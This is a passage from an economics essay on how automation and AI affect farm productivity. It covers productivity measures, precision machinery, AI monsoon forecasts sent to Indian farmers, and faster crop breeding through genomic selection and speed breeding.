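These sources are hard to separate. Labour and capital together earn all the income in the model, so land has to count as capital, and a hybrid that yields more grain per hectare may be recorded as better "machines". ERS adjusts fertiliser and pesticide for quality, so an improved weedkiller may count as more input, not as higher productivity. The 1.5 points are therefore a poor measure of what plant breeders achieved, but they do show that a good part of farm growth had little to do with replacing people. This matters for AI because software that helps breeders raises output in a different way from software that drives a tractor.

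### Two ways to measure, and a slowdown

ERS reports farm TFP growth of 1.40% a year for 1948–2023, less than half of Jones and Tonetti's 3.3%. The two figures cover much the same farms but measure productivity differently. ERS compares everything farms produce with everything they use, including materials. Jones and Tonetti subtract materials from output first, then compare the remaining value added with labour and capital.

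A farm that sells $100 of grain and spends $55 on seed, fertiliser and fuel has a value added of $45. If the farmer harvests 1% more from the same inputs, sales rise to $101 and productivity on the ERS measure rises by 1%. Value added rises from $45 to $46, or 2.2%, because the same extra dollar is measured against a smaller base. Value added suits a comparison with private business, which Jones and Tonetti measure in the same way. The ERS figure, which is lower, is a better guide to how much more food the same resources can produce.

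Productivity growth has also weakened. Averaged across the ERS periods, it was about 1.6% a year from 1948 to 2000 and about 0.45% from 2000 to 2019. Virginia Tech's GAP Initiative (2026) puts the peak in the 1980s, at 2.1%, and the rate for 2011–2020 at 0.28%. In a separate USDA dataset, built for international comparisons, American farm productivity fell very slightly in that decade. An essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, suggests several causes, including research budgets that stagnated for much of the late twentieth century and a general tendency for innovation to get harder.

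Farm TFP growth then jumped to 3.19% a year from 2019 to 2023, faster than in any ERS period since 1979–1981. Four years of data are too few to show that new technology caused the jump. ERS warns that weather, pests and short-term policy can move the figures a good deal before they return to trend. Floods kept American farmers from planting millions of acres in spring 2019, which made that year a low starting point. Inputs also fell by 3.35% a year up to 2021 and then recovered. ERS plans to publish figures through 2025 at the end of 2027, and those should show whether any of the jump lasted.

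### Why so much saved labour did not produce explosive growth

Machines replaced most farm workers, yet farm output grew by only 1.5% a year. This is some evidence that AI could automate most work without causing rapid growth, but farm output alone understates what automation did for the economy. Americans did not want fifteen times as much food, so farmers used most of the productivity gain to employ fewer people. By 2000, nearly seven million fewer people worked on farms than in 1950, and what they or their children produced elsewhere counts as the output of factories, hospitals and offices.

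World figures partly avoid this problem, because demand for food grew much faster in poorer countries. Even so, global farm output has risen by only 2–3% a year since the 1960s, according to USDA ERS's *International Agricultural Productivity*. Productivity growth, which depends less on demand than output growth does, was also modest. Even on the generous value-added measure, mechanisation, chemistry and breeding together raised productivity by only 3.3% a year over seven decades.

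Costs explain a good deal of this. Replacing workers can save at most what they cost, and only once. ERS puts labour, including contract labour, at 12% of production expenses on American farms, though that leaves out the unpaid time of farmers and their families. A fuller figure is labour's share of farm value added, 34.5% in 2021. Jones and Tonetti have a formula for the gain when machines do a group of tasks in unlimited quantity and everything else stays the same. Applied to all the work that people still do on farms, with an elasticity of 0.3, it gives (1 ÷ 0.655)^(0.3 ÷ 0.7), a one-off rise in value added of about 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rise would be 53%. Either would be a large gain for farmers, but less than two years of explosive growth.

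The remaining work is also unevenly spread. Labour makes up 40% of expenses on fruit and nut farms, where machines still struggle with many picking jobs, so AI could help a lot there, more than in wheat fields. The long decline in farm employment ended around 1990, and hired jobs rose from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024. Approved positions for seasonal foreign workers under the H-2A visa grew from about 48,000 in 2005 to 385,000 in 2024. Real farm wages rose by 1.9% a year over the past decade, which gives growers a reason to buy capable picking robots once they are available.

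The farm record cannot test the central idea behind explosive growth, in which machines do the research as well as the work. Farm machines did no research. They freed workers, a few of whom may have become scientists, so any feedback from automation to research ran through people. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in their simulations of the future, and growth there still speeds up slowly while weak links remain.

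### More research for the same gains

Cheap intelligence would enter farming most directly through research, where the record looks discouraging at first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) compared research effort with results in computing, medicine and farming. It divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then calculated how much growth each one produced. For maize and soybeans, as Clancy recounts, effort rose about sixfold on a broad measure that includes work on pesticides and fertilisers, and by more on a narrow one limited to breeding and genetic engineering, while yields kept growing at roughly the old pace. If yields rise by the same number of bushels each year, their percentage growth rate falls. Two bushels an acre was 1.6% of the American maize yield in 1996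 and 1.1% in 2025.

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that productivity growth per unit of research has fallen, but deny that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. They first object that Bloom and colleagues assume research takes effect at once, or within five years in their farm data, while studies of agriculture usually spread the benefit of a year's research over 35 to 50 years. On that view, research done in the 1970s, on smaller budgets, contributed much to the yields of the 2000s.

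They also argue that farm knowledge loses its value over time, as when a disease overcomes a variety's resistance, so breeders have to keep working just to stop yields from falling. If research spending stays constant for long enough, all of it eventually goes to maintenance and productivity stops growing. Flat yields despite a rising budget may therefore reflect how quickly existing knowledge is losing its value, and are weak evidence about the breeders' skill.

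American farmers grew 33 named varieties of wheat in 1919 and 186 in 2019, while the average age of the varieties in their fields fell from 36 years to 9. By the mid-2010s, about 70 new varieties were entering use each year, compared with 20 to 30 a year in the 1990s, though the number of wheat-breeding scientists stayed at around 200. Relative to the accumulated stock of past research, the number of new varieties each year stopped declining in the early 1990s and has risen since about 2000.

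This is good evidence that breeders now produce varieties more efficiently, but a new variety does not necessarily yield more. Since 1970, American law has given breeders patent-like rights over new varieties, which is a reason to release more of them whether or not each is much better than the last. Wheat yields rose by about 1% a year on average over the century, but the growth was linear, so the percentage gain has been shrinking. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Alston and Pardey largely agree with them on that question, which is the one that matters for forecasts of explosive growth.

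Optimists can answer that millions of artificial researchers might increase research effort far more than sixfold. But given the lags Alston and Pardey describe, a surge of farm research beginning now would take many years to have its full effect, unless AI also shortened the steps between a promising idea and a farmer's field.

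## What have precision machines and AI weather forecasts changed on working farms?

Computers have steered tractors for about 25 years, long enough to measure the software's value from farm accounts. AI weather forecasts are newer, but India's government texted one to 38 million farmers in 2025, and economists had already tested similar services in randomised trials. Both tools change how much of each input a farmer applies, and where and when, but not the biology of the crop.

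### What the machines do and what they save

A driver who steers by eye overlaps each pass with the last to avoid leaving an untreated strip. Automatic steering uses a satellite receiver and a correction signal to locate the tractor to within a few centimetres, and a motor steers it so that each pass just meets the last. With an implement 12 metres wide, removing a 60-centimetre overlap cuts the driving by 5%, which saves fuel, time and 5% of whatever the implement is spreading.

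Few fields are perfect rectangles, so a sprayer with a 36-metre boom often passes over ground it has already covered. Section control maps the treated area and shuts off any nozzles or planter rows about to cover it again, which saves chemicals and seed. Turn compensation adjusts the flow along the boom to keep the dose even when the sprayer turns. If the middle of the boom follows a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the outer tip follows one of 48 metres and the inner tip one of 12, so the outer tip moves four times as fast. With the same flow from every nozzle, plants near the inner tip would get four times the dose of those near the outer tip.

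Variable-rate application requires a map of the field. To make one, farmers or their advisers take soil samples on a grid or use a yield monitor, a sensor in the combine harvester that records how much grain each part of the field yields. Software uses the map to set a rate for each part of the field, and the spreader or planter adjusts as it moves. The farmer uses less fertiliser where the soil already has plenty but may use more on poorer ground, so the total does not always fall.

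Farms have adopted automatic steering much faster than variable-rate application. *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult* (Fiechter, 2026) reports which precision technologies 570 Kansas farms were using by 2022.

| Tool | What it mainly saves | Kansas farms using it, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steering | Fuel, hours, inputs lost to overlap | Nearly 80% |
| Yield monitor | Nothing directly; it supplies data | More than 60% |
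| Section control | Chemicals and seed | About 50% |
| Grid soil sampling | Nothing directly; it supplies data | 40% |
| Variable-rate fertiliser | Fertiliser on rich soil | More than 20% |
| Variable-rate seeding | Seed on poor soil | 15% |

*Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, a USDA Economic Research Service report based on national surveys, found that farmers in 2019 used automatic steering on well over half of the land under maize, soybeans, cotton, rice, sorghum and winter wheat. Yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate application were common on maize and soybeans, but each covered only 5–25% of the land under the other four crops.

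### What farmers gained

*Farm Profits and Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (Schimmelpfennig, 2016) used USDA surveys to estimate how these tools affected American maize farms at a time when fewer farms had them. Large farms tend to be more profitable and to adopt new tools early, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefits, and the estimates correct for this. Mapping raised operating profit by almost 3%, automatic steering by 2.5% and variable-rate application by 1.1%. After overhead costs, the gains from mapping and steering were between 1.5% and 2%. Small farms that used any of the three spent 60–70% less on hired labour. Large farms that adopted mapping and steering spent more, perhaps because they hired specialists to manage the data.

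The more recent Kansas study followed the same farms from 2002 to 2022. Fiechter and three co-authors scored each farm's efficiency every year by comparing its revenue and costs with those of that year's best-performing farms, then checked whether the score rose after the farm adopted a particular set of tools. Only two of the 17 combinations they examined raised overall efficiency on average: automatic steering alone, and yield monitors together with grid soil sampling. With the other 15, extra revenue did not clearly cover the cost of the equipment. Among the least efficient quarter of farms, five combinations helped, most of them sets of four or more tools, but these farms stayed well behind the best ones.

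The Kansas scores probably understate gains that all farms shared, because each farm is scored relative to the best farms of the same year. If automatic steering helped the best farms as much as the rest, the scores would not show that gain. They also leave out comfort. A driver who no longer has to hold a straight line for twelve hours may think the equipment is worth buying even if it only breaks even, and Fiechter considers comfort a good reason to buy it.

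Fiechter explains the pattern by noting that automatic steering works as soon as someone installs it, while a yield map is only as useful as the decisions a farmer makes with it. Farmers have needed decades to learn how to use such maps. AI software that reads them as well as a good agronomist could greatly shorten that learning.

But perfect advice about fertiliser adds little profit for farmers already near the best rate, because profits change little there. If the profit from fertiliser rises and then falls along a parabola as the rate increases, a farmer who applies 20% too much or too little loses 0.2², or 4%, of the maximum profit from fertiliser. One who is 10% off loses 1%. Most experienced farmers are already near the peak, which would also explain why variable rates brought the smallest gain in the 2016 estimates.

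Equipment makers report larger benefits. *AEM Study Quantifies the Benefits of Precision Agriculture* (Wartgow, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, whose members include sellers of these machines, and Kearney, a consulting firm that is also a member. The study credits precision tools with 5% higher productivity, 8% less fertiliser, 9% less herbicide, 7% less fuel and 5% less water. An executive at the tractor maker AGCO says the numbers help when the industry asks lawmakers for incentives and tax breaks.

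The study's estimate that a 5% gain in yield is worth $66,000 a year per 1,000 acres looks too high, because it implies revenue of $1,320 an acre. At 2025's record average yield and a price of about $4 a bushel, an acre of maize brought in about $750, so a 5% gain would be worth about $37,000. The percentages are more plausible, though they come from the industry's own model and are higher than the Kansas accounts suggest. But a 5% gain spread over 25 years is only 0.2% a year. The study projects another 6% from full adoption, and the two gains together would equal about five months of growth at 30% a year.

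### Camera sprayers and driverless tractors

Most farmers who spray weeds still cover the whole field. A camera-guided sprayer photographs the ground ahead of the boom, and a neural network identifies the weeds and opens only the nozzles that will pass over them. How much herbicide this saves depends on how weedy the field is. If each burst covers half a square metre and weeds are scattered at random, the machine sprays about 10% of a field with one weed in every five square metres, and about 63% of a field with two weeds in every square metre.

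John Deere reported that customers using its camera sprayers on about a million acres in 2024 saved an average of 59% of the herbicide they would otherwise have sprayed. The company's figure leaves out the soil-acting herbicides that many farmers still spread over the whole field early in the season. Herbicide is only about 5% of the cost of growing maize, so halving the herbicide bill would lower total costs by two or three percent, before paying for the cameras. Any weed the cameras miss can set thousands of seeds, which would raise the herbicide bill in later years.

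Use of camera-guided spraying is still limited. The *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) covered 93 American dealers who supply field-crop farmers and often spray for them. Only 4% offered camera-guided spraying, though another 19% planned to within three years, and it accounted for 7% of herbicide applications. But dealers who sprayed for customers used automatic steering on 85% of the area and section control on 76%. Of the dealers surveyed, 4% offered robotic weeding and 27% applied seed, fertiliser or chemicals from drones.

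A driverless tractor adds cameras on every side to the automatic steering that most large tractors already have. If the software cannot identify an object in the images, the tractor stops and sends pictures to a person, who decides whether it should go on. John Deere showed its first such tractor in 2022 and started with tillage, where a missed strip does little harm.

Driverless machines save grain farms little in wages. A tractor pulling a 12-metre implement at 9 kilometres an hour covers roughly 23 acres an hour, allowing for turns. At $20 an hour, the driver costs less than a dollar an acre per pass, and the driver's wages for five passes are less than 1% of what an acre of maize earns. In February 2026, Purdue University was still asking whether driverless machines could compete once farmers had paid for the hardware and subscriptions.

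Driverless tractors may help farmers more by getting work done on time than by saving wages. A farmer who can't find a driver in the two best weeks for planting may lose far more than the driver's pay, and a machine that works through the night helps most when rain has left only a few dry days. Driverless tractors could also be smaller and so compact the soil less. Manufacturers built ever larger tractors partly to spread one driver's pay over more land, but several light machines could do the same work if none needed a driver.

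Robots have gone furthest on dairy farms. Dutch farmers have used milking robots since 1992. A cow walks into the stall when she wants milking, and sensors find her teats. One robot serves about 60 cows. Farmers no longer have to milk at fixed hours twice a day, but each cow still needs feed and must calve before she gives milk.

### How AI forecasts the weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and starts from the latest measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. A supercomputer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate each cell's state a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day.

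To build an AI weather model, researchers train a neural network on about forty years of reconstructed global weather until it can predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. They then feed its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. Training takes a lot of computing, but some finished models run on a desktop computer. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. Hybrid models use physics equations for large-scale winds and a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as clouds.

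The low running cost of AI weather forecasts matters most in poorer countries, where forecasts have been worst. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries are less accurate than seven-day forecasts in rich ones.

Farmers in much of India need to know when the monsoon will reach their own fields. If they sow after a few early showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings die, but if they wait too long, the season is shorter and yields fall. Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and a leading physics-based model predict when lasting rain begins. This happens only once a year, so recent years provide few test cases. Because AI models run quickly, the researchers could also make forecasts for 1965–1978, before the models' training data began,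 and compare them with India's rain-gauge records.

In central India, most models beat the historical average date by about two days when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. Further ahead, most did about as well as the average date or worse. They also gave higher probabilities than the outcomes justified. For the Indian programme, the researchers chose Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, and AIFS, a fully learned model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, partly because both were practical to run every week.

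### The forecast that 38 million farmers received

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models with historical records. The method starts with what a farmer already knows. Around 18 degrees north, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon arrives in the week after 26 June. But a farmer still waiting on 26 June can rule out earlier dates. The monsoon arrives after that day in about 21% of years, so the chance that it comes in the following week is 9 ÷ 21, or about 42%.

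This calculation from 124 years of rain records did better than the uncorrected NeuralGCM forecasts, so a forecaster can easily send farmers something worse than their own judgement. Aitken and colleagues then used a regression to combine the calculation with the heaviest five-day and lightest ten-day rainfall that each AI model predicted for each of the next four weeks. The regression gives the probability that the monsoon will start in each of those weeks, or later. Its weights depend on how far ahead the forecast looks, so the AI models can count for more in the first week and the historical record for more in the fourth. A predicted wet spell also counts for less early in the year, when a dry spell is likely to follow.

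They tested the blend by leaving out one year at a time and forecasting it from the others. Their main measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. One week ahead, the blend scored about 15% better than the updated historical record. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks. The AI models had trained on some of the test years, which could make their results look better than they should, and the advantage was smaller in 1965–1978.

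The 2025 monsoon reached Kerala, on India's southern tip, on 24 May. This was eight days early, so people further north had reason to expect early rain. Five days later, the monsoon stopped advancing for more than two weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause and scored about 20% better than the historical averages.

The messages were less precise than a farmer would like, giving probabilities by week for squares about 220 kilometres wide, within which the rains can start on very different dates. In seven of these squares, the rains began before any message went out, and in five more a message arrived one to three days late.

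### What farmers did with forecasts

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how farmers use a monsoon forecast, from a 2022 trial in the state of Telangana. The researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to receive insurance against poor rains and 100 to receive neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon, using a statistical method rather than one of the new AI models. The trial still shows what farmers do when they have a good forecast early.

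The forecast was for an average monsoon start date, so it was good news for farmers who had expected the monsoon late and bad news for those who had expected it early. The table compares each group with farmers in the control villages who had similar expectations.

| Effect of the forecast | Bad news: later than expected | As expected | Good news: earlier than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | No change | +21% |
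| Spending on inputs | About −10%, imprecise | No change | +31% |
| Yield | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Farm profit | −$400, imprecise | No clear change | −$65, imprecise |
| Farm profit, farms without floods | −$341, imprecise | −$96, imprecise | +$498, imprecise |

Farmers clearly acted on the forecast, but its effect on income is much less certain. Heavy floods in July destroyed crops, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Results from farms that escaped the floods are consistent with the forecast having worked, but the estimates are rough.

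Across all the villages that received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an index of household welfare rose slightly. The welfare gain was largest among farmers who got bad news, although their farm profits seem to have fallen by far more than their income from other businesses rose. This is hard to explain and may partly reflect noise in the profit figures. The most important result for food supply is that there was no sign the forecast raised yields per hectare, though it led some farmers to plant a fifth more land and others a fifth less.

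Aitken and colleagues argue that yields and profits from a single season cannot show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a 30% risk of drought has chosen sensibly, even if it rains and the seed yields less than another variety would have. They propose checking whether farmers change their decisions in response to the forecast. This fairly tests whether farmers find a forecast useful, provided they understand it correctly, but it doesn't measure how much the forecast is worth.

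Two larger trials, in 2024 and 2025, should help, but their results are not out. Only the 2025 trial used AI forecasts. Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that gives farmers advice by phone, helped run both. According to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, the 2024 trial sent text messages to 9.45 million farmers in five states, using forecasts from the Potsdam Institute and India's weather service. In Telangana, the researchers randomly chose whether 30% or 90% of farmers in each sub-district would receive the start date, and surveyed about 2,500 farmers around harvest.

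In the 2025 trial, described in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, 57 areas of the state of Odisha got voice calls and texts, while 61 got only texts. The trial can therefore measure the effect of adding calls, but not the effect of the forecast itself. Neither registry entry gives results.

Surveys so far offer encouraging but weak evidence. India's Press Information Bureau reported that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation after the 2025 forecast, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. PxD's 2025 phone surveys in Odisha also oversampled farmers who had listened to past calls, who were presumably more likely to act.

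The evidence on harvests is better for digital advice. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a free phone service in Odisha with 13,675 rice farmers. Those with access received 45–50 recorded calls a season on planting, fertiliser, pests and bad weather, and listened to most of the recording in about ten of them. According to PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025), their yields rose by 1.7% and their harvests by 4.1%, so they must also have harvested more land. Severe crop losses became 10% less common. Harvests were 9.4% larger where too much rain had fallen in a short time, but the service brought no gain in areas hit by severe river flooding. These results rely on farmers' own reports, though satellite images gave no sign that those with and without access reported differently.

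In Maharashtra, another Indian state, a 2012 study found that sending farmers weather and market information by text did not change their behavior. They got up to a hundred messages a month, so many farmers may have missed or ignored the forecasts.

### A hundred dollars for every dollar?

The economist Michael Kremer, whose team helped build the 2025 forecast, told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that such forecasts likely generate "more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested by the government". Kremer also co-founded PxD, which designed the messages, and sits on its board.

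The cost in this claim is more certain than the benefit. The Innovation Commission, whose staff work at a University of Chicago laboratory, puts the total cost of the 2025 programme at about 2.7 cents per farmer, including building the forecast and testing the messages. To return a hundred times that, the forecast has to be worth an average of $2.70 to each farmer who received it. If 31–52% of them changed their plans, those farmers would need to gain about $5 to $9 each.

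No one has yet measured whether farmers gained from the AI weather forecasts. The Innovation Commission points to four earlier trials that found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, and even the lowest would give a return of 185 to 1. But those trials tested other services, including a phone service in Odisha that gave farmers advice over dozens of calls and one in Colombia that also sent them crop prices.

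The Telangana trial is closer. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that people in the comparison villages ate about $13 worth of food a month. The trial's 7% increase in food is therefore worth about 90 cents per person, and a family of four would pass $2.70 within a month. However, staff in that trial explained the forecast to farmers in person, with the backing of a respected research institute, and a text message is easier to ignore.

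Kremer's ratio is therefore plausible but unproven, and it could be right even if the forecast did very little for each farmer. A gain of $2.70 for each of 38 million farmers would total about $100 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $500 billion that farming adds to India's economy each year. At $141 each, the top of the range, the gain would be about 1%. Because the messages are cheap, the forecast could be an excellent use of public money and still hardly affect the growth of farm output.

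### Better choices under the same rain

In May 2026, India's weather service launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that it covers 3,196 local areas and gives new probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. A separate pilot in Uttar Pradesh predicts rainfall on a one-kilometre grid.

More detailed forecasts are not always more accurate. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that AI makes convincing farm-level forecasts easy to produce, while the measurements needed to check them may not exist. Several leading AI models also predict light rain on days that turn out dry. This barely affects their average error, but it could leave a farmer with few forecast dry days for harvesting. If buyers cannot tell good forecasts from bad ones,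 cheap, poor forecasts may drive out the rest, and farmers who lose a crop to a bad forecast may distrust the next one.

The first season showed the limits of forecasting. The weather service had separately predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). Rainfall across India that June was 40% below normal (Sharma, 2026, *June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall*). About half of India's cropland has no irrigation. A farmer there who knew in May that June would be dry could have sown later, chosen a hardier crop or looked for other work, but could not have replaced the missing rain.

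The Telangana researchers estimate that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields there by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%. A forecast can prevent the larger loss of a failed sowing, or of money spent on a crop that won't have time to ripen. But even a perfect forecast would not restore the lost weeks, so a farmer who plans well still harvests less than in a good year.

Precision machines have a similar limit. Steering, section control and camera sprayers reduce waste, so they can save no more than farmers now waste. Fertiliser, pesticides and fuel make up roughly a quarter of the cost of growing maize in the United States, so the 7–9% savings that equipment makers report would lower total costs by about 2%. These savings raise productivity but add almost nothing to the harvest.

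## How much faster can new crop varieties be bred?

Better seed can raise harvests, which better steering and spraying mostly cannot do. But *Faster, Smarter, Precise* (Mladenov, Šućur and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time from first cross to registered variety at ten to fifteen years for crops such as wheat. AI can remove some of those years, but it could help more by letting breeders choose good parents sooner, so that each round of crossing starts from better plants.

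### From first cross to registered variety

A wheat breeder begins by crossing two parents with complementary strengths, such as high yield and resistance to a disease. The seeds of that cross grow into nearly identical plants, which carry one set of genes from each parent. When those plants pollinate themselves, the genes reshuffle and every offspring is different. The breeder cannot yet sell seed from the best one, because its offspring would also differ. Each round of self-pollination halves the number of genes at which a plant carries two different versions. After four rounds about 6% of them are still mixed, and after six fewer than 2%. Each round takes a season in the field, so crossing and inbreeding take three to seven years.

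Breeders then spend four or five years on multi-environment trials. Multiplying the seed and registering the variety takes another one to three years. The table uses the midpoint of each range and shows what happens when inbreeding gets faster.

| Stage | Usual range, years | Midpoint | Inbreeding cut to one year | No inbreeding at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing and inbreeding | 3–7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
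| Multi-environment trials | 4–5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Seed increase and registration | 1–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8–15 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Speed-up | | | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

Cutting inbreeding to one year makes the whole process only about 1.5 times faster, and eliminating inbreeding makes the process 1.8 times faster, because most of the remaining time is spent on testing and registration. This is consistent with a wheat programme cited by Mladenov and colleagues, which combined faster generations with DNA-based selection and went from twelve years to seven, or 1.7 times faster.

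Maize breeders have already made much of this time saving. A commercial maize hybrid is a cross between two pure lines, and many breeders now make those lines as doubled haploids. They grow a plant with only one set of chromosomes and then double the set, which gives a completely pure line in 12 to 18 months. The technique works poorly in some other important crops.

### Why choosing parents sooner matters more

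Release time, the years from first cross to a variety on sale, is a fixed delay. Suppose a programme's new lines improve by 1% a year and farmers get them after 11.5 years. If breeders cut the delay to 7.5 years, farmers receive varieties that are four years newer and about 4% better. This gain happens once, and the varieties then improve by 1% a year, as before.

To change the 1%, breeders have to change how quickly they get from one set of parents to the next. They don't have to wait for a variety to reach the market, or even to finish its trials, before crossing it again. Geneticists write the yearly genetic gain as the breeder's equation:

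gain per year = i × r × σA ÷ L

- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations of whatever the breeder ranks them by. Choosing the best tenth gives an i of 1.75.
- r is the accuracy: the correlation between the breeder's ranking and the candidates' true breeding values, meaning the merit they pass on to their offspring. A perfect ranking has an r of 1 and a random one has an r of 0.
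- σA is the additive genetic standard deviation: how widely the candidates' true breeding values vary. If they were all equal, choosing among them would achieve nothing.
- L is the cycle time in years.

A breeder who tests candidates thoroughly in the field might have an accuracy of 0.8 and need five years per cycle. That cycle length is realistic for a company: *Evolution of population structure in a commercial European hybrid dent maize breeding* describes a five-year cycle at the French seed company Limagrain. The yearly gain is 1.75 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.28 standard deviations. A second breeder who picks parents from their DNA alone, with an accuracy of only 0.5, but completes a cycle every year gains 1.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.875 standard deviations per year, about three times as much. The second breeder gains more per year as long as their accuracy stays above 0.16.

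In one German maize population, the genetic standard deviation was about 4% of the average yield. At that value, the slow breeder's yields rise about 1.1% a year and the fast breeder's about 3.6%.

The equation also shows what would limit the gains from abundant AI. Software can rank far more candidates than people can test, but selection intensity rises slowly with the number of candidates. Choosing the best hundredth instead of the best tenth raises i from 1.75 to only 2.67, and choosing the best thousandth raises it to 3.37. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, and cycle time cannot fall below the length of one generation. These limits still leave a lot of room for improvement. A breeder who selected the best tenth with perfect predictions and grew three maize generations a year would gain 1.75 × 1 ÷ ⅓ = 5.25 standard deviations a year, or about 21% of yield in the German population. Nobody can predict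 that well, and the gains would soon slow anyway, since σA shrinks as the best gene versions spread to every plant.

### Predicting yield from DNA

In genomic selection, breeders choose parents by predicting their performance from their DNA. They first grow a training set of a few hundred or a few thousand lines at several sites, weigh the harvests and read each line's DNA at thousands of markers, which are points where plants commonly differ. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each version of a marker is associated with higher or lower yield. With these estimates, breeders can clip a leaf from an untested seedling, read its markers, add up the estimated effects and decide within weeks whether to use it as a parent.

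Most markers only sit close to the genes that matter on the chromosome, and plants tend to inherit the two together. The model predicts that a seedling will perform like the tested lines it most resembles. Its predictions are therefore most accurate for close relatives of the training set and get worse as crossing separates markers from genes.

The second use of genomic selection is to save field space. A breeder with 5,000 new lines can test 1,000 and predict how the rest would perform, or use predictions to drop the worst lines before any trial. This raises i but does not change L. Programmes that use DNA predictions only in this way will not get the threefold gain in the example above.

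The plant geneticist Chris Gaynor and colleagues (2017) proposed splitting a breeding programme in two. One part improves the population by repeatedly crossing the plants with the best predicted performance. The other periodically takes plants from that population and turns them into varieties through the usual trials. The slow trials delay each variety but not the next round of crossing. In computer simulations at equal cost, the split programme produced roughly two and a half times the genetic gain of a conventional one.

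More sophisticated AI may raise accuracy, though the evidence so far is modest. *AI-integrated digital breeding for crop improvement* (Son and Park, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 prediction methods on six crop datasets in which a neural network performed best on average, but it still treats the older linear models as the benchmark. Adding measurements of gene activity helps with some traits and populations but adds little for others, and breeders would have to repeat the measurements at each growth stage and site. The models mostly lack field data. Most programmes do not predict from DNA at all. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in plant breeding* (Aggarwal, Rathore and colleagues, 2026) reports that most breeders worldwide, especially in poorer countries, still rely on controlled crosses, field statistics and experience. These breeders could gain a lot from prediction methods that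 are already twenty years old.

### Six generations a year

Speed breeding shortens a plant's life cycle. Growers make wheat, barley, chickpeas and peas flower early by keeping them under lamps for about 22 hours a day, at around 22 °C while the lamps are on and 17 °C while they are off. They harvest the seeds unripe, 10 to 20 days after flowering, and dry them in an oven for up to a week to break their dormancy so they can sow them immediately. Crops that flower when days are short need different conditions. Soybeans given ten hours of bluish light a day flower about 23 days after sowing and mature within 77 days, which allows nearly five generations a year.

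In the protocols that Mladenov and colleagues reviewed, breeders got four to seven generations a year from cereals such as wheat and from cool-season legumes. In a field they get one, or two to three with a winter nursery in a warmer country. *Speed breeding* (Blinkov, Kroupin and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers took rapeseed from a cross to pure lines within a year and a half, and spring cereals and legumes within a year, as in the table above.

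Lighting and temperature control account for more than half of the cost of running chambers. *Multinational Team Charts a "Field to Factory" Blueprint for Transforming Crop Breeding* (2026), from the Chinese genomics company BGI, describes a proposed indoor "plant breeding factory" that would cost very roughly $500,000 to $850,000 a year to run. A large seed company could easily pay that, but many public programmes in poor countries could not, and some lack a reliable electricity supply.

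Breeders also learn little about yield from plants grown in a chamber. Chamber results are a good guide to some traits in the field, including plant height. Scores for Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease of wheat, correlated at 0.92 between chamber and field. But one study found no correlation for the number of spikelets on a wheat ear, which helps determine yield, and Mladenov and colleagues conclude that breeders cannot judge yield or drought tolerance without field tests. Seeds dried before they ripen also germinate less well and produce weaker plants.

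On its own, speed breeding only speeds up inbreeding, which is the smaller gain. Combined with genomic selection, it can shorten the breeding cycle itself, because breeders can use DNA to predict the yield they can't measure in a growth chamber. A wheat breeder could in principle choose new parents every two or three months.

### What rapid cycling has achieved in maize

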